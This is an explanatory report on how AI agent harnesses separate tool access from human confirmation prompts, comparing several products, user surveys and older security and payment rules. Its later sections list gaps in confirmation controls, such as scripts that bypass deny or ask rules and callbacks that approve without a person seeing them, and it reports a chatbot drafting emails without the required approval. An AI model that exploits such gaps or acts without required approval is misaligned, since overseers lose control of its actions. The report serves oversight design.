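# Tool access and human confirmation in AI agents: whether granting one should remove the other

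## Two meanings of "allowed" in agent software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software, such as a command shell, an email account or a payment service. The model itself only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, which is a request to run one operation with specific arguments, such as deleting a particular folder. The software around the model, called the harness, then runs the operation, blocks it, or asks a person to decide and waits for the answer. It returns the result to the model, which writes its next request, and this repeats until the task is done or something stops it.

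People set the rules in the harness because it sits between the request and its effect. Many products let them keep an allowlist, a list of "allowed" tools, but the word "allowed" is ambiguous. For an assistant connected to an email account, "sending is allowed" can mean that the assistant is able to send mail at all, or that it may send mail without checking with anybody. An access limit determines whether the agent can use a tool, while a standing approval lets matching calls run without the confirmation prompt that a person would otherwise answer before each one.

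| | With a standing approval | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inside the access limit | The call runs at once | The harness asks a person, or refuses if nobody can answer |
| Tool outside the access limit | The call cannot run, and the approval has no effect | The call cannot run |

The disputed cell is the top right one, where the agent has the tool but still has to ask before using it. A product can't offer this combination if it treats a single list as both a limit on access and a waiver of confirmation, because giving the agent a tool also removes the prompts for it. The two readings of the list also differ on tools that are missing from it. A missing tool is unavailable if the list limits access, but the agent can still request it if the list only records standing approvals. A list with one harmless entry may therefore describe a very confined agent or a very capable one.

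### How one harness decides a call

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same harness as the company's coding agent, Claude Code, shows the difference in detail. Its documentation lists six steps that a tool call passes through, in this order.

1. Hooks run. A hook is the developer's own code, which the harness executes before the call. It can deny the call or pass it on. If it returns "allow", the call still has to get through steps 2 and 3.
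2. The harness checks the deny rules. A match ends the matter, whatever the session's mode and whatever a hook returned.
3. The harness checks the ask rules. A match sends the call to step 6 for confirmation, even in the mode that otherwise skips prompts.
4. The permission mode applies. This is a setting for the whole session. `bypassPermissions` approves nearly every call that has got this far, with a few exceptions such as deleting the user's home folder. `acceptEdits` approves file edits and simple file commands inside the working directory. `default` and `dontAsk` decide nothing here and hand the call on.
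5. The harness checks the allow rules, which include the entries in `allowed_tools`. A match runs the call. Some calls need no approval in the first place, such as reading a file in the working directory, and they also go through at this step.
6. Whatever remains goes to a callback named `canUseTool`, a function that the developer supplies and that can show a prompt to a person. In `dontAsk` mode the harness skips the callback and denies the call.

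The `plan` mode holds back edits while the model drafts a plan, and the `auto` mode sends calls to a second model that approves or blocks them in place of a person.

`allowed_tools` comes fifth, after the deny rules, the ask rules and the mode, and this position explains most of its behaviour. A new entry can let a call run that would otherwise have waited for an answer to a prompt, but it cannot make any call fail. Leaving a tool off the list does not remove it, and Anthropic says that such a tool "is still available to Claude".

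### The same list in three modes

Suppose a developer wants an agent that only reads files and therefore sets `allowed_tools=["Read"]`. During the task, the model tries to read a file outside the working directory, edit a source file, and run a shell command that pushes code to a server. No hooks, deny rules or ask rules apply.

In `default` mode, the read matches the allow rule at step 5 and runs. The edit and the push match no rule and go to the callback. If the developer has connected the callback to a person, that person gets a prompt for each. If there is no callback and no other approver, the harness denies both.

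In `dontAsk` mode, the read runs as before, but the harness denies the edit and the push without prompting anyone. This is close to what the developer had in mind, and Anthropic recommends pairing the list with this mode for a locked-down agent. However, read-only shell commands can run without being on the list, and so can the tool that starts a subagent, a helper agent with its own instructions.

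In `bypassPermissions` mode, the harness approves all three requests at step 4 and never checks the list. Anthropic states in its guide to permission modes that allow rules have no effect in this mode.

So in every mode, the read runs without a prompt and the model can still request the edit and the push. The mode alone determines what happens to those two requests. The `Read` entry does little. Reads inside the working directory would have run without a prompt even if the list were empty, an allow rule does not cover reads from network paths, and the entry has no effect in bypass mode.

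To remove a tool, a developer lists its bare name in `disallowed_tools`, which hides it from the model altogether. Deny rules also apply in bypass mode. A deny rule for a folder is weaker. It blocks the agent's file tools and the shell commands that the harness recognises as writing to that folder, but a script that the agent runs can still open the files. For that case, Anthropic points developers to a sandbox, where the operating system enforces the limits.

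Developers can also make the opposite mistake of putting a safety check in the callback and then listing the tool that the check was meant to cover. Calls to a listed tool normally bypass the callback, so the check does not run. The TypeScript version of the SDK now prints a warning when a program combines a callback with a bare tool name in the list, which suggests that the mistake is not rare.

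Under the same allow rules, what happens to an unlisted call can also depend on how the program starts. Since version 2.1.283, Anthropic has made `auto` the built-in starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, so the call can be left to a reviewing model. From version 2.1.302, SDK programs that set no mode start in `default`, where the call can be left to a person or to nobody.

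### How other products divide the settings

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate control for each meaning of "allowed". According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. The usual preset combines a writable workspace with approval on request, so the agent reads, edits and runs commands freely in the project folder but asks before it edits outside it or uses the network.

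Codex sets sandbox access separately from the approval policy, so how often a session prompts the user is not a reliable measure of its risk. With the approval policy set to `never`, an agent in a read-only sandbox can only read files and never interrupts anyone, which suits automated test runs. The same policy with full access leaves the agent with neither sandbox nor prompts, a combination that OpenAI labels dangerous and does not recommend.

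The controls overlap when a Codex command needs something outside the sandbox. Codex prompts the person to allow that action, and the answer affects both what the agent can reach and whether it has to wait. Confirmation in Codex therefore often extends the agent's access, whereas in the email example it leaves the assistant's access unchanged.

Qoder, another coding agent, uses terms similar to the Claude SDK's but makes their meaning clearer. In Qoder's *Permission Control*, the field `tools` determines which tools are visible to the model, `allowedTools` pre-approves some of them, and `disallowedTools` denies tools. The worked example makes Read, Grep (a text search) and Bash (the shell) visible, pre-approves Read and Grep, and denies Bash. Bash is therefore visible to the model, but the harness refuses every request to use it. Leaving Bash out of `tools` would have had much the same effect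 without the wasted requests. In the Java version, an empty `tools` list counts as no setting at all, so a developer who leaves it empty to make no tools available gets the default tools instead.

GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* clearly separates two layers of control in the command-line version of Copilot. The option `--available-tools` restricts which tools the model can choose from, and `--allow-tool` lets it use a tool without asking the user for approval. Allowing a tool that is not in the available set has no effect, which is the case shown in the bottom left cell of the table above.

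GitHub's example of the two layers working together also shows that limiting an agent to certain tools restricts it only as much as the broadest of those tools does. The session has a shell, an editor and some search tools, and it pre-approves all commands of the version-control program git except `git push`. GitHub describes the session as unable to reach the internet, but also warns that a shell command can do anything the user's account can do, including make network requests. Removing the web tools therefore does not take the session offline while the shell remains.

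Google's Gemini CLI, also a command-line agent, has one set of rules with three possible outcomes. According to Google's *Policy engine*, `allow` runs the call without asking, `ask_user` prompts the user, and `deny` blocks the call. A `deny` rule that covers a whole tool also hides it from the model. When nobody is present to answer, `ask_user` becomes `deny`. Here too, `allow` means standing approval, and the lack of an `allow` rule does not by itself hide a tool from the model.

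Gemini CLI differs from the others in how it settles conflicts. In the Claude SDK, Qoder and Copilot a deny rule beats an allow rule regardless of who wrote either. Gemini CLI picks the matching rule with the highest priority:

final priority = tier base + (rule priority ÷ 1000)

In Gemini CLI, a policy rule's score is its tier's base number plus its priority divided by 1,000. The rule's author sets the priority, from 0 to 999. The base ranges from 1 for built-in rules to 5 for an administrator's, with the user's at 4. An administrator's rule with priority 20 scores 5.020 and overrides any user rule, since those score at most 4.999. Within one tier, an allow rule with priority 200 overrides a deny rule with priority 100. Someone reading a policy file therefore has to compare the scores of conflicting rules to know whether a prohibition holds.

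Gemini CLI also has separate settings for access and confirmation when tools come from an outside server. These servers connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. In Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, `includeTools` limits which of a server's tools the agent gets, and `trust` skips every confirmation for that server. In an older format of the same settings, `coreTools` limited the tools and `allowedTools` waived confirmation, according to Google's *Gemini CLI Configuration*. Google set June 18 as the date for Antigravity CLI to replace Gemini CLI for unpaid and Google One users, so those users have since had to switch.

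Agent Skills is a shared format for packaging instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. A skill's author can include an `allowed-tools` field, which Agent Skills' *Specification* describes as a list of tools "pre-approved to run". This gives the listed tools standing approval, but the document's summary table describes the field as "pre-approved tools the skill may use", which a reader could easily take to mean that the skill may use no others. The format has no field that limits access. The *Specification* also marks `allowed-tools` as experimental, with support that may vary between agents. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and cited this field as an example. Claude Code treats the field as a grant. For skills that it downloads from a user's account, Anthropic sends the grant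 through the normal permission flow, and an organisation can switch such grants off.

| Product | Limits what the agent can use | Waives the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | `disallowed_tools` | `allowed_tools`, permission mode |
| Codex | sandbox mode | approval policy |
| Qoder | `tools`, `disallowedTools` | `allowedTools`, permission mode |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | `--available-tools`, `--excluded-tools`, `--deny-tool` | `--allow-tool` |
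| Gemini CLI, policy rules | `deny` | `allow` |
| Gemini CLI, per MCP server | `includeTools`, `excludeTools` | `trust` |
| Agent Skills | none | `allowed-tools` |

Every tool setting here with "allow" in its name waives confirmation, but the same products use the word differently elsewhere. In Codex's network rules, OpenAI uses `allow` to make a domain reachable, which is an access limit in the strict sense. Google describes `includeTools` as "allowlist behavior", although it doesn't waive confirmation. A person who has learned what "allow" means for websites will misread it in tool settings.

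### What two surveys found in deployed products

Documentation describes how a vendor intends a setting to work. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026), security researchers at the University of Washington, tested how the settings work in practice. In late May and early June 2026, they examined five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (a desktop agent), Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat mode and its agent mode. For each, they opened a new account, granted a small permission where the product offered one, such as access to a test mailbox or a folder, and requested tasks that the setting should have permitted. They repeated this under each available setting, then revoked the permission and checked whether the agent had lost it.

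The products clustered at two extremes, and ChatGPT had a mode at each. Chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission attached, and the researchers found no way to give approval in advance. Agent mode, which works through a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking for permission, which chat mode required.

Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes created email drafts without asking, even when the permission for doing so was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. They attribute it to a model that reviews the action without telling the user, though they could not see inside the product to confirm that. The harm in this case is slight because the drafts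 were not sent. But the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so if "Needs approval" does not reliably produce a prompt, users who want to confirm each action can only prevent unapproved ones by blocking the tool.

Revoking permission was also a problem. In Claude Cowork, once a session had permission to delete files in a folder, it kept that permission even when the user returned to the session later. The only ways the researchers found to revoke it were to use operating system features or uninstall the app.

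Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 systems, mostly from research papers, that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Twelve tried to reduce the work of writing rules, for example by accepting plain language or by predicting the rules from the task. Twelve enforced rules through fixed code or a person's answer, without relying on a model's judgement. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission afterwards, two of them only between sessions. Apart from Cowork, the commercial agents did better than the research systems at letting users make such changes.

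Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, covered more ground in less detail. They coded 59 papers and 21 production systems as of April 2026, relying on public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports for the products. They use the counts to argue that human participation in agents' security decisions is indispensable. Limits on what the agent can touch ("scope configuration") appeared in 16 of the 21 systems, approval of individual actions while the agent runs in 15, and written policies in 14. Most vendors, then, ship both an access limit and a confirmation prompt, and the survey treats them as separate categories, as does the table at the start of this section.

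The distinction is less clear in the survey's discussion of the "always allow" button. Wang and colleagues write that each click widens the agent's boundaries, and they call the result scope creep. That is not quite right for a command the agent could already run after a prompt, because the click adds a standing approval without extending what the agent can access. The description does fit a prompt at a sandbox boundary, as in Codex, where a lasting approval gives the agent more access. In both cases, approvals accumulate, and most of the systems they examined don't prompt the user to revoke them.

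They found only two products that offered any way to narrow scope: OpenClaw and the administrator policies of the code editor Cursor. That count looks too low today. GitHub documents a Copilot command, `/reset-allowed-tools`, that withdraws every approval given during a session and clears the saved ones for the current project, though someone still has to remember to use it.

In their April survey, Wang and colleagues found no production system that used a model to judge an agent's actions against the user's request, an approach they call intent anchoring, and they presented this as industry's verdict on it. Claude Code's `auto` mode now does something very close to this. Anthropic describes a reviewing model that blocks actions going beyond what the user asked for, and interactive sessions start in this mode unless the user or an organisation chooses otherwise. Google describes a Gemini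 CLI setting, off by default, under which a model writes security rules from the user's prompt and enforces them. In the systems surveyed in April, an agent that skipped the confirmation prompt was mostly relying on a rule that a person had written or clicked, but in a growing share of sessions it now relies on another model's judgement of what that person would have wanted.

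## The case for letting a grant replace confirmation

The simplest view is that a grant should remove the prompts. A user who allows a tool has made a decision, and the harness should carry it out without asking again.

### Consent given in advance

The more exactly an allow rule describes a tool call, the less a confirmation prompt can add. Suppose a developer writes a rule allowing `npm test`, the command that runs a JavaScript project's tests, and an hour later the agent requests exactly that command. A prompt would ask the developer to repeat a decision they had already made. They would probably be in a worse position to make it the second time, since they wrote the rule while thinking about permissions and would answer the prompt in the middle of other work.

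How specific a grant must be is open to argument, but Anthropic has set a standard for approvals that users give in conversation. When the reviewing model in Claude Code's `auto` mode blocks an action, the user can clear the block by telling the agent to go ahead, but only if the message names the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. A force push, for example, overwrites the history of a branch on a server, so the user must name the branch, and "you can force-push" is not enough. The approval covers one action unless the user says it applies to later ones too.

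The argument from prior consent works only if a rule is specific and its author understood that it waived confirmation. By that standard, many allowlist entries are poor evidence of consent. Someone who writes a rule for `npm test` has plainly agreed to let the agent run the tests without asking, but someone who ticks "send" for a connected mailbox may have meant only to grant access.

Developers seem more willing to agree to specific requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 81.3% said they were more likely to grant a request when its scope was clearly bounded, while 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each time. Willingness to grant one bounded request doesn't imply willingness to grant every later one like it.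 Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, and 33.6% of their respondents admitted they had become less careful over time. So a rule created by clicking "always allow" at the twentieth prompt is weaker evidence of a decision than a rule the same person sat down and wrote.

### Work with nobody there to ask

A scheduled job that reaches a confirmation prompt at 2 a.m. can wait until morning or go on without the action. Claude Code supports both. If the developer has connected a callback, the run waits for its response. With the option `--permission-prompts none`, the harness denies any action that would have caused a prompt, tells the model that nobody can approve the request and that it shouldn't retry, and lists the denials at the end. A person doesn't examine the action before it runs in either case, which is the purpose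 of the prompt.

Anything the job needs must therefore be approved before the job starts. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent runs a test suite and fixes the failures, with the shell and the tools for reading and editing files approved in advance. Without those approvals, the agent could not edit any files.

Some engineers already leave agents to work unattended. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests (proposed code changes for others to review). He also often keeps three or four sessions open in parallel and checks them when he needs to, so a confirmation prompt may wait a while even during the day. His case shows the value of uninterrupted work, but because he relies on a reviewing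 model, it doesn't show that allow rules alone make such work safe.

The argument from unattended work is sound but narrow. A confirmation prompt is useless when nobody can answer it, but whoever sets up the job can still deny the agent everything the job doesn't need. An overnight agent can run the tests freely, have no permission to deploy, and leave its changes for someone to merge in the morning. The argument also doesn't apply when a person is at the keyboard, and a product that applies one list of allowed tools the same way in both settings removes that person's prompts too.

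### What frequent prompts lead people to do

For attended sessions, the defenders' case rests on how much prompts interrupt users. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that reviewing requests defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, when asked to fix a failing test, would stop for approval before running the tests, before editing the source file, and before rerunning the tests. Over one week of interactive command-line sessions, Kiro prompted before 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests.

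The complaint is less about lost time than about people who tire of prompts and switch them all off. In that week, 13.4% of the Kiro sessions started with `trust-all-tools`, which does this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a higher figure for Claude Code, with 25% of interactive sessions starting in bypass mode as of June 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that Codex users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and full access.

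All three companies published these statements while promoting a reviewing model as the solution, and the session counts don't show why users chose to start without prompts. Some may have been working in a disposable container, where bypass mode is easier to defend. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems based on 290 reports, gives better support for the causal claim. Eighty of the reports involved actions that the user had set to run without approval. The study concludes that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to that setting, since a session can otherwise involve hundreds of prompts.

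If that is right, the realistic alternative to a standing approval is often bypass mode. An allow rule for the tests and the formatter removes the most repetitive prompts but keeps the one before a push to the server, whereas bypass mode removes every prompt. A harness that required confirmation for every test run could therefore end up with fewer checks on the calls that matter.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

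The defenders can put this as a comparison of costs. Let p be the chance that a call is harmful, L the loss if it runs, d the reviewer's catch rate, and c the cost of interrupting the person. Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the person stops a share d of the harmful calls, which leaves p × (1 − d) × L, and the interruption adds c. The prompt is worth having when the first figure is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

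p × d × L > c

This reasoning is older than language models. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. At a low probability it did nothing, in the middle range it asked, and at a high probability it opened the calendar without asking. Each threshold was the probability at which the two neighbouring options had equal expected utility. The inequality above gives the upper threshold, between asking and acting, with an added factor for a person who often fails to spot the problem. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) made a similar comparison for everyday security advice such as password rules. Where it could estimate the benefit, following the advice cost users more than the attacks did, so ignoring the advice was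 rational.

The values p = 1 in 1,000, L = $10,000 and c = $0.50 are illustrative. In a test with paid testers that Anthropic commissioned, d was 13.6% overall and about 5% late in long sessions.

| Loss L | Catch rate d | Saving per prompt, p × d × L | Saving minus c |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 13.6% | $1.36 | +$0.86 |
| $10,000 | 5% | $0.50 | $0.00 |
| $1,000 | 13.6% | $0.14 | −$0.36 |
| $1,000 | 5% | $0.05 | −$0.45 |

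With the larger loss, the prompt saves more than it costs at the higher catch rate and breaks even at the lower one. With the smaller loss, it costs more than it saves at both rates. At d = 13.6%, the prompt saves money only if the loss exceeds about $3,700.

These results depend on c. For someone whose time costs $60 an hour, $0.50 is 30 seconds, which is plausible for a prompt that breaks their concentration but much too high for a reflexive click. At c = $0.05, the prompt would be worth its cost in the third row and break even in the fourth. The catch rate also probably rises with c, because a person who reads each command properly spends more time on each prompt and catches more problems. Combining a careful reader's cost with a careless reader's catch rate therefore makes prompts look worse than they are.

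Users also refuse requests in order to steer the agent, which the comparison omits. Kiro's users refused 2.9% of requests, or about one in 34. If only one call in 1,000 is harmful, nearly all of those refusals must have had some other reason, such as a harmless command that took the work in the wrong direction. At $0.50 a prompt, each refusal costs about $17 in interruptions, which is worth it if the refusal saves the user half an hour of misdirected work.

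### Prompts that weaken other prompts

Against this, c may be too low because it counts only the interruption itself. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) treats human attention as a scarce resource and argues that every unnecessary prompt imposes a cost on everything else that needs the same attention. It even discusses a tax on prompts, of the kind economists propose for pollution. In the terms used here, an extra prompt may lower d for all the prompts after it. If n similar prompts follow and each loses δ of its catch rate, the condition becomes:

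p × d × L > c + n × δ × p × L

If L is $10,000 and one prompt lowers the catch rate on each of 50 later prompts by a tenth of a percentage point, the new term adds another $0.50 to the prompt's cost. At the 13.6% catch rate, the prompt's net benefit falls from $0.86 to $0.36.

Some evidence suggests that scrutiny falls with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewing code differs from answering a permission prompt, and better code could explain part of the rise.

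In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how fatigue would affect a person reviewing 125 hand-labelled agent actions. The simulated reviewer judges perfectly up to a fixed number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to examine every action. The best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. Fatigue also can't make a reviewer much worse if they already catch only 5% of dangerous actions, so the case for showing people fewer prompts is strongest while they still read them.

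One response is to limit the agent's questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives an agent an interruption budget, a maximum number of questions per session, and scores each session by its task reward minus a penalty for the attention it used. A needless confirmation then uses up a question the agent might need later. The budget covers only questions the agent chooses to ask, so prompts that the harness forces would need a separate budget.

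### Where the argument holds

The argument is strongest for narrow, reversible actions. A formatter changes the layout of source code, and version control can restore the old layout. Even if one run in 100 went wrong and cost $5 to repair, a reviewer who caught every error would save only five cents per prompt. That is a tenth of the assumed cost of asking, so the prompt would not be worthwhile however attentive the reviewer was.

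The case for letting a grant replace confirmation weakens when one rule covers calls with very different consequences, because the chance of a mistake and the resulting loss then vary within the rule. Suppose a rule allows an assistant to send email. Of every 100 messages, 99 are internal notes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 mistake. The other goes to the whole customer list, with a 1 in 50 chance of a $20,000 mistake. If confirmation catches 13.6% of mistakes, it saves just over one cent per note and $54.40 on the customer message. Prompting for all 100 costs $50 and saves about $56, so it is barely worth doing, and if each prompt cost slightly more, it would be better to waive them all. Prompting only for the customer message costs $0.50 and keeps nearly all the benefit, but that isn't possible under a rule that treats all email the same.

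Practitioners already make this distinction when they set up and use their agents. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of `auto` mode and checks each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against what the agent could get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be". A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set his agent not to approve messages to other people on its own.

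Defenders reply that these faults come from broad rules and that people should write narrower ones, such as allowing `npm test` but not every `npm` command, or allowing routine git commands but keeping a prompt for `git push`. Anthropic builds the same idea into `auto` mode, which suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code and keeps narrow ones such as `npm test`. In OpenAI's Codex, a call to an outside tool always requires approval if the tool's own definition marks it as destructive.

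Wording a grant narrowly gives limited protection, because the same command can have different effects at different times. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains at the time. A prompt that displays only the command would help little either, so this weakness counts against confirmation as well as against the grant.

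The reply also depends on people writing narrow rules, but many of the shell rules that Anthropic found among its users in June 2026 allowed almost any command. The same manager at Garner Health described curating lists of approved commands by hand as tedious, and the harness still rejected commands that developers had chained together. Each command that a narrow list fails to cover triggers another prompt, and a user who is tired of prompts can stop them fastest by broadening the rule.

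## The case for keeping confirmation after access is granted

The case for keeping confirmation is that a user who broadens a rule to stop the prompts has decided very little about any single call the rule covers. Granting access means that an agent may send email at some time, whereas approving a prompt means that it may send this message to this person now. Someone can sensibly grant the access and still refuse a particular message, so a harness shouldn't treat the grant as approval of every message.

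### An email with the wrong attachment

Suppose a bookkeeper lets an assistant send mail from her account and asks it to send a bakery its September invoice. The folder holds the bakery's invoice and a second file that lists what every client owes. The model attaches the second file. The tool call contains the right address and a covering note, but it would show the bakery what every other client owes.

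No reasonable access limit would catch this. The assistant needs the send tool and the folder to do its job, and the bakery is a known contact. The bookkeeper could bar attachments or outside recipients, but either limit would also block the message she asked for. The mistake is sending this file to this recipient, and that combination doesn't exist until the model writes the call. The bookkeeper can check the call at that point because she knows who should see which figures, even though she never put that into a rule.

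A user can be right to let an assistant send messages for her even if it will occasionally send one that nobody would approve. Suppose it sends 200 messages a month. One has a wrong attachment that costs her $400, and each of the other 199 saves her $3 of work. The access is worth $597 − $400 = $197 a month even if she never catches the error, yet she would refuse that one message if she saw it. When she granted access, she was judging the messages as a whole.

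A confirmation prompt helps only if it shows the details of the specific call. "Allow the assistant to send an email?" repeats a question the user already answered when connecting the account. A useful prompt shows the recipient, the attachment's name and preferably the attachment's first page.

A rule that allows an agent to run `npm test` specifies the whole command, but a rule that allows it to "send email" leaves the recipient, text, attachment and timing undecided.

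### Older systems that separate the two

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists eight design principles for protecting information on shared machines. Under one of them, "least privilege", every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. The principle is mainly about access, and by following it the bookkeeper would leave out a tool for deleting mail. But the job requires only one message to the bakery, and permission to send anything to anyone far exceeds that. Requiring confirmation limits what the agent can do on its own without taking the tool away.

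The principle of "separation of privilege" applies more directly to confirmation. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. In the email case, the model holds one key because it writes the call, and the person at the prompt holds the other. A standing approval gives both keys to the model. The second key protects very little if the person approves calls by reflex, without looking at them.

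Saltzer and Schroeder also described something close to a confirmation prompt, which they called a "prescript". This is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, and it gives people a chance to judge whether the access is needed. It might impose a day's delay, or require a second person to make the same request. The person already has the authority, and the prescript governs its use, much as a police officer who may search houses still needs a warrant for a particular house. They mostly applied prescripts to changes in access lists, but noted that a system could invoke one on every access to a piece of data.

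Another principle in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" is that protection must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly, which counts against frequent prompts. The paper treats all eight of its principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so it supports keeping a second check available but not a prompt before every action.

Sudo, a Unix program that lets a user run commands with another account's rights, usually the administrator's, has separate settings for the two decisions. According to Arch Linux's *sudoers(5)*, the manual for sudo's rule file, an administrator lists the commands that a user may run, and sudo asks for a password by default. A tag, `NOPASSWD`, waives the password. One example in the manual reads:

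`ray rushmore = NOPASSWD: /bin/kill, PASSWD: /bin/ls, /usr/bin/lprm`

On the machine "rushmore", the user ray may run three commands with administrator rights, but only `kill`, which stops running programs, works without a password. If the administrator deleted the `PASSWD:` tag, the other two wouldn't need a password either, because a tag applies to every command after it until the opposite tag appears. The example illustrates syntax rather than good judgement, since it requires a password for `ls`, which only lists files and is safer than `kill`.

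Sudo shows that access and confirmation can be set separately, but it is weaker evidence that people should approve each action. The password verifies who is typing but doesn't check whether they meant to run this command. After one correct password, sudo accepts further commands from the same terminal for five minutes without asking for it.

### A payment code for one amount and one payee

European payment rules come closer to requiring approval of a single action. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires banks and other payment providers to apply "strong customer authentication", which combines at least two of something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. This produces a code that the provider may accept only once, so the customer can't reuse the code that opened the account to pay a bill.

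For online payments, the regulation also requires dynamic linking. The provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the code works only for that amount and that payee. If an agent has logged in and prepared a €90 payment to a florist, and the amount then changes to €900, the provider must reject the account holder's code for the €90 payment.

Claude Code's harness can deny a tool call if other software changes it after Anthropic's server has reviewed it. An email harness could similarly cancel a person's approval whenever the recipient or the attachment changes.

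The regulation also lets providers skip the authentication in several cases, most of which resemble settings in agent software.

| Exemption | Main conditions | Closest setting for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee | The payer authenticated when adding the payee to a list | Standing approval for one recipient |
| Recurring payment | Same amount and payee, authenticated the first time | Standing approval for one exact call |
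| Small online payment | Up to €30, with a cap of €100 in total or five payments since the last authentication | Standing approval that runs out with use |
| Transfer to oneself | Both accounts belong to the same person at the same provider | No prompt for actions that affect nobody else |
| Low-risk payment | The provider scores each payment, and its amount and the provider's fraud rate stay within limits | Approval by a reviewing model |

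Logging in does not by itself grant any of these waivers. A payer must authenticate to add a payee to the trusted list before paying that payee without a code, so the payer has to confirm the waiver. A provider that relies on risk scores must also keep its fraud rate at or below a reference figure and have its method audited at least once a year.

European payment law gives some support to standing approval. Its exemption for trusted payees has no limit on the amount, so a payer can deliberately grant a broad waiver. The analogy is limited, though, because payment authentication exists largely to stop impostors, while a confirmation prompt mostly guards against mistakes by an agent the user chose. Dynamic linking is the part of the rules that applies best to agents, because it shows the payer the details of one transaction.

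These rules were still in force in early November 2026, although their replacement was well advanced. Berryman (2026), a payments practitioner, reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that on 29 October the EU Council had adopted its positions on a new Payment Services Regulation and a companion directive by 27 votes to none. Parliament still had to vote.

Merchants can collect some payments under an earlier agreement without a fresh authentication. In *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* (2026), Berryman reads the Council's text as excluding purchases an agent makes because the customer asked for them. A standing mandate that the customer gives to the merchant itself would still count. On this reading, asking an agent to shop doesn't waive authentication at the checkout, though this is one practitioner's interpretation of a text that isn't yet law.

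### How a confirmation survives a grant

Agent software can also separate access from confirmation. In Claude Code, ask rules take precedence over both allow rules and bypass mode, so a user can allow every git command and still be asked to confirm each `git push`. Ask rules also apply in `auto` mode. Anthropic normally gives shell command prompts a button that approves the command and switches the session to `auto`, but it omits the button when an ask rule caused the prompt, because switching modes would not stop those prompts.

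Anthropic documents three further mechanisms, each for a different party. The author of an MCP server can mark a tool as requiring user interaction, for instance because it includes a consent step. An organisation can set a connector tool, which links Claude to an outside service, to "ask", and the harness then passes along the organisation's approval requirement as the reason. A developer who writes a custom tool with the TypeScript SDK can give it the policy `always_ask`.

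| Mechanism | Who sets it | With a matching allow rule | In `auto` mode | In bypass mode | In `dontAsk` mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask rule | Whoever controls the settings file | Asks | Asks | Asks | Denies |
| User-interaction mark | Author of the MCP server | Asks | Asks | Asks | Denies |
| Organisation's "ask" setting | Organisation | Asks | Asks | Asks | Denies |
| `always_ask` | Developer of the custom tool | Asks | May run without asking | May run without asking | Denies |

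`always_ask` is the weakest of the four, despite its name. It overrides an allow rule, but in `auto`, `plan` and bypass modes the harness can approve the call before anyone sees the question. A developer who needs a person's answer in every mode should use an ask rule.

The other three have gaps as well. In an SDK program, the question goes to the developer's callback, which may return an answer without showing anything to a person. An ask rule for a shell command matches the command as written, so a script that has the same effect under another name may not trigger it. The organisation's setting works only in sessions that receive it. The user-interaction mark is a field with Anthropic's name in it, and Claude Code has supported it only since version 2.1.199, so a server's author can't assume that other harnesses support it.

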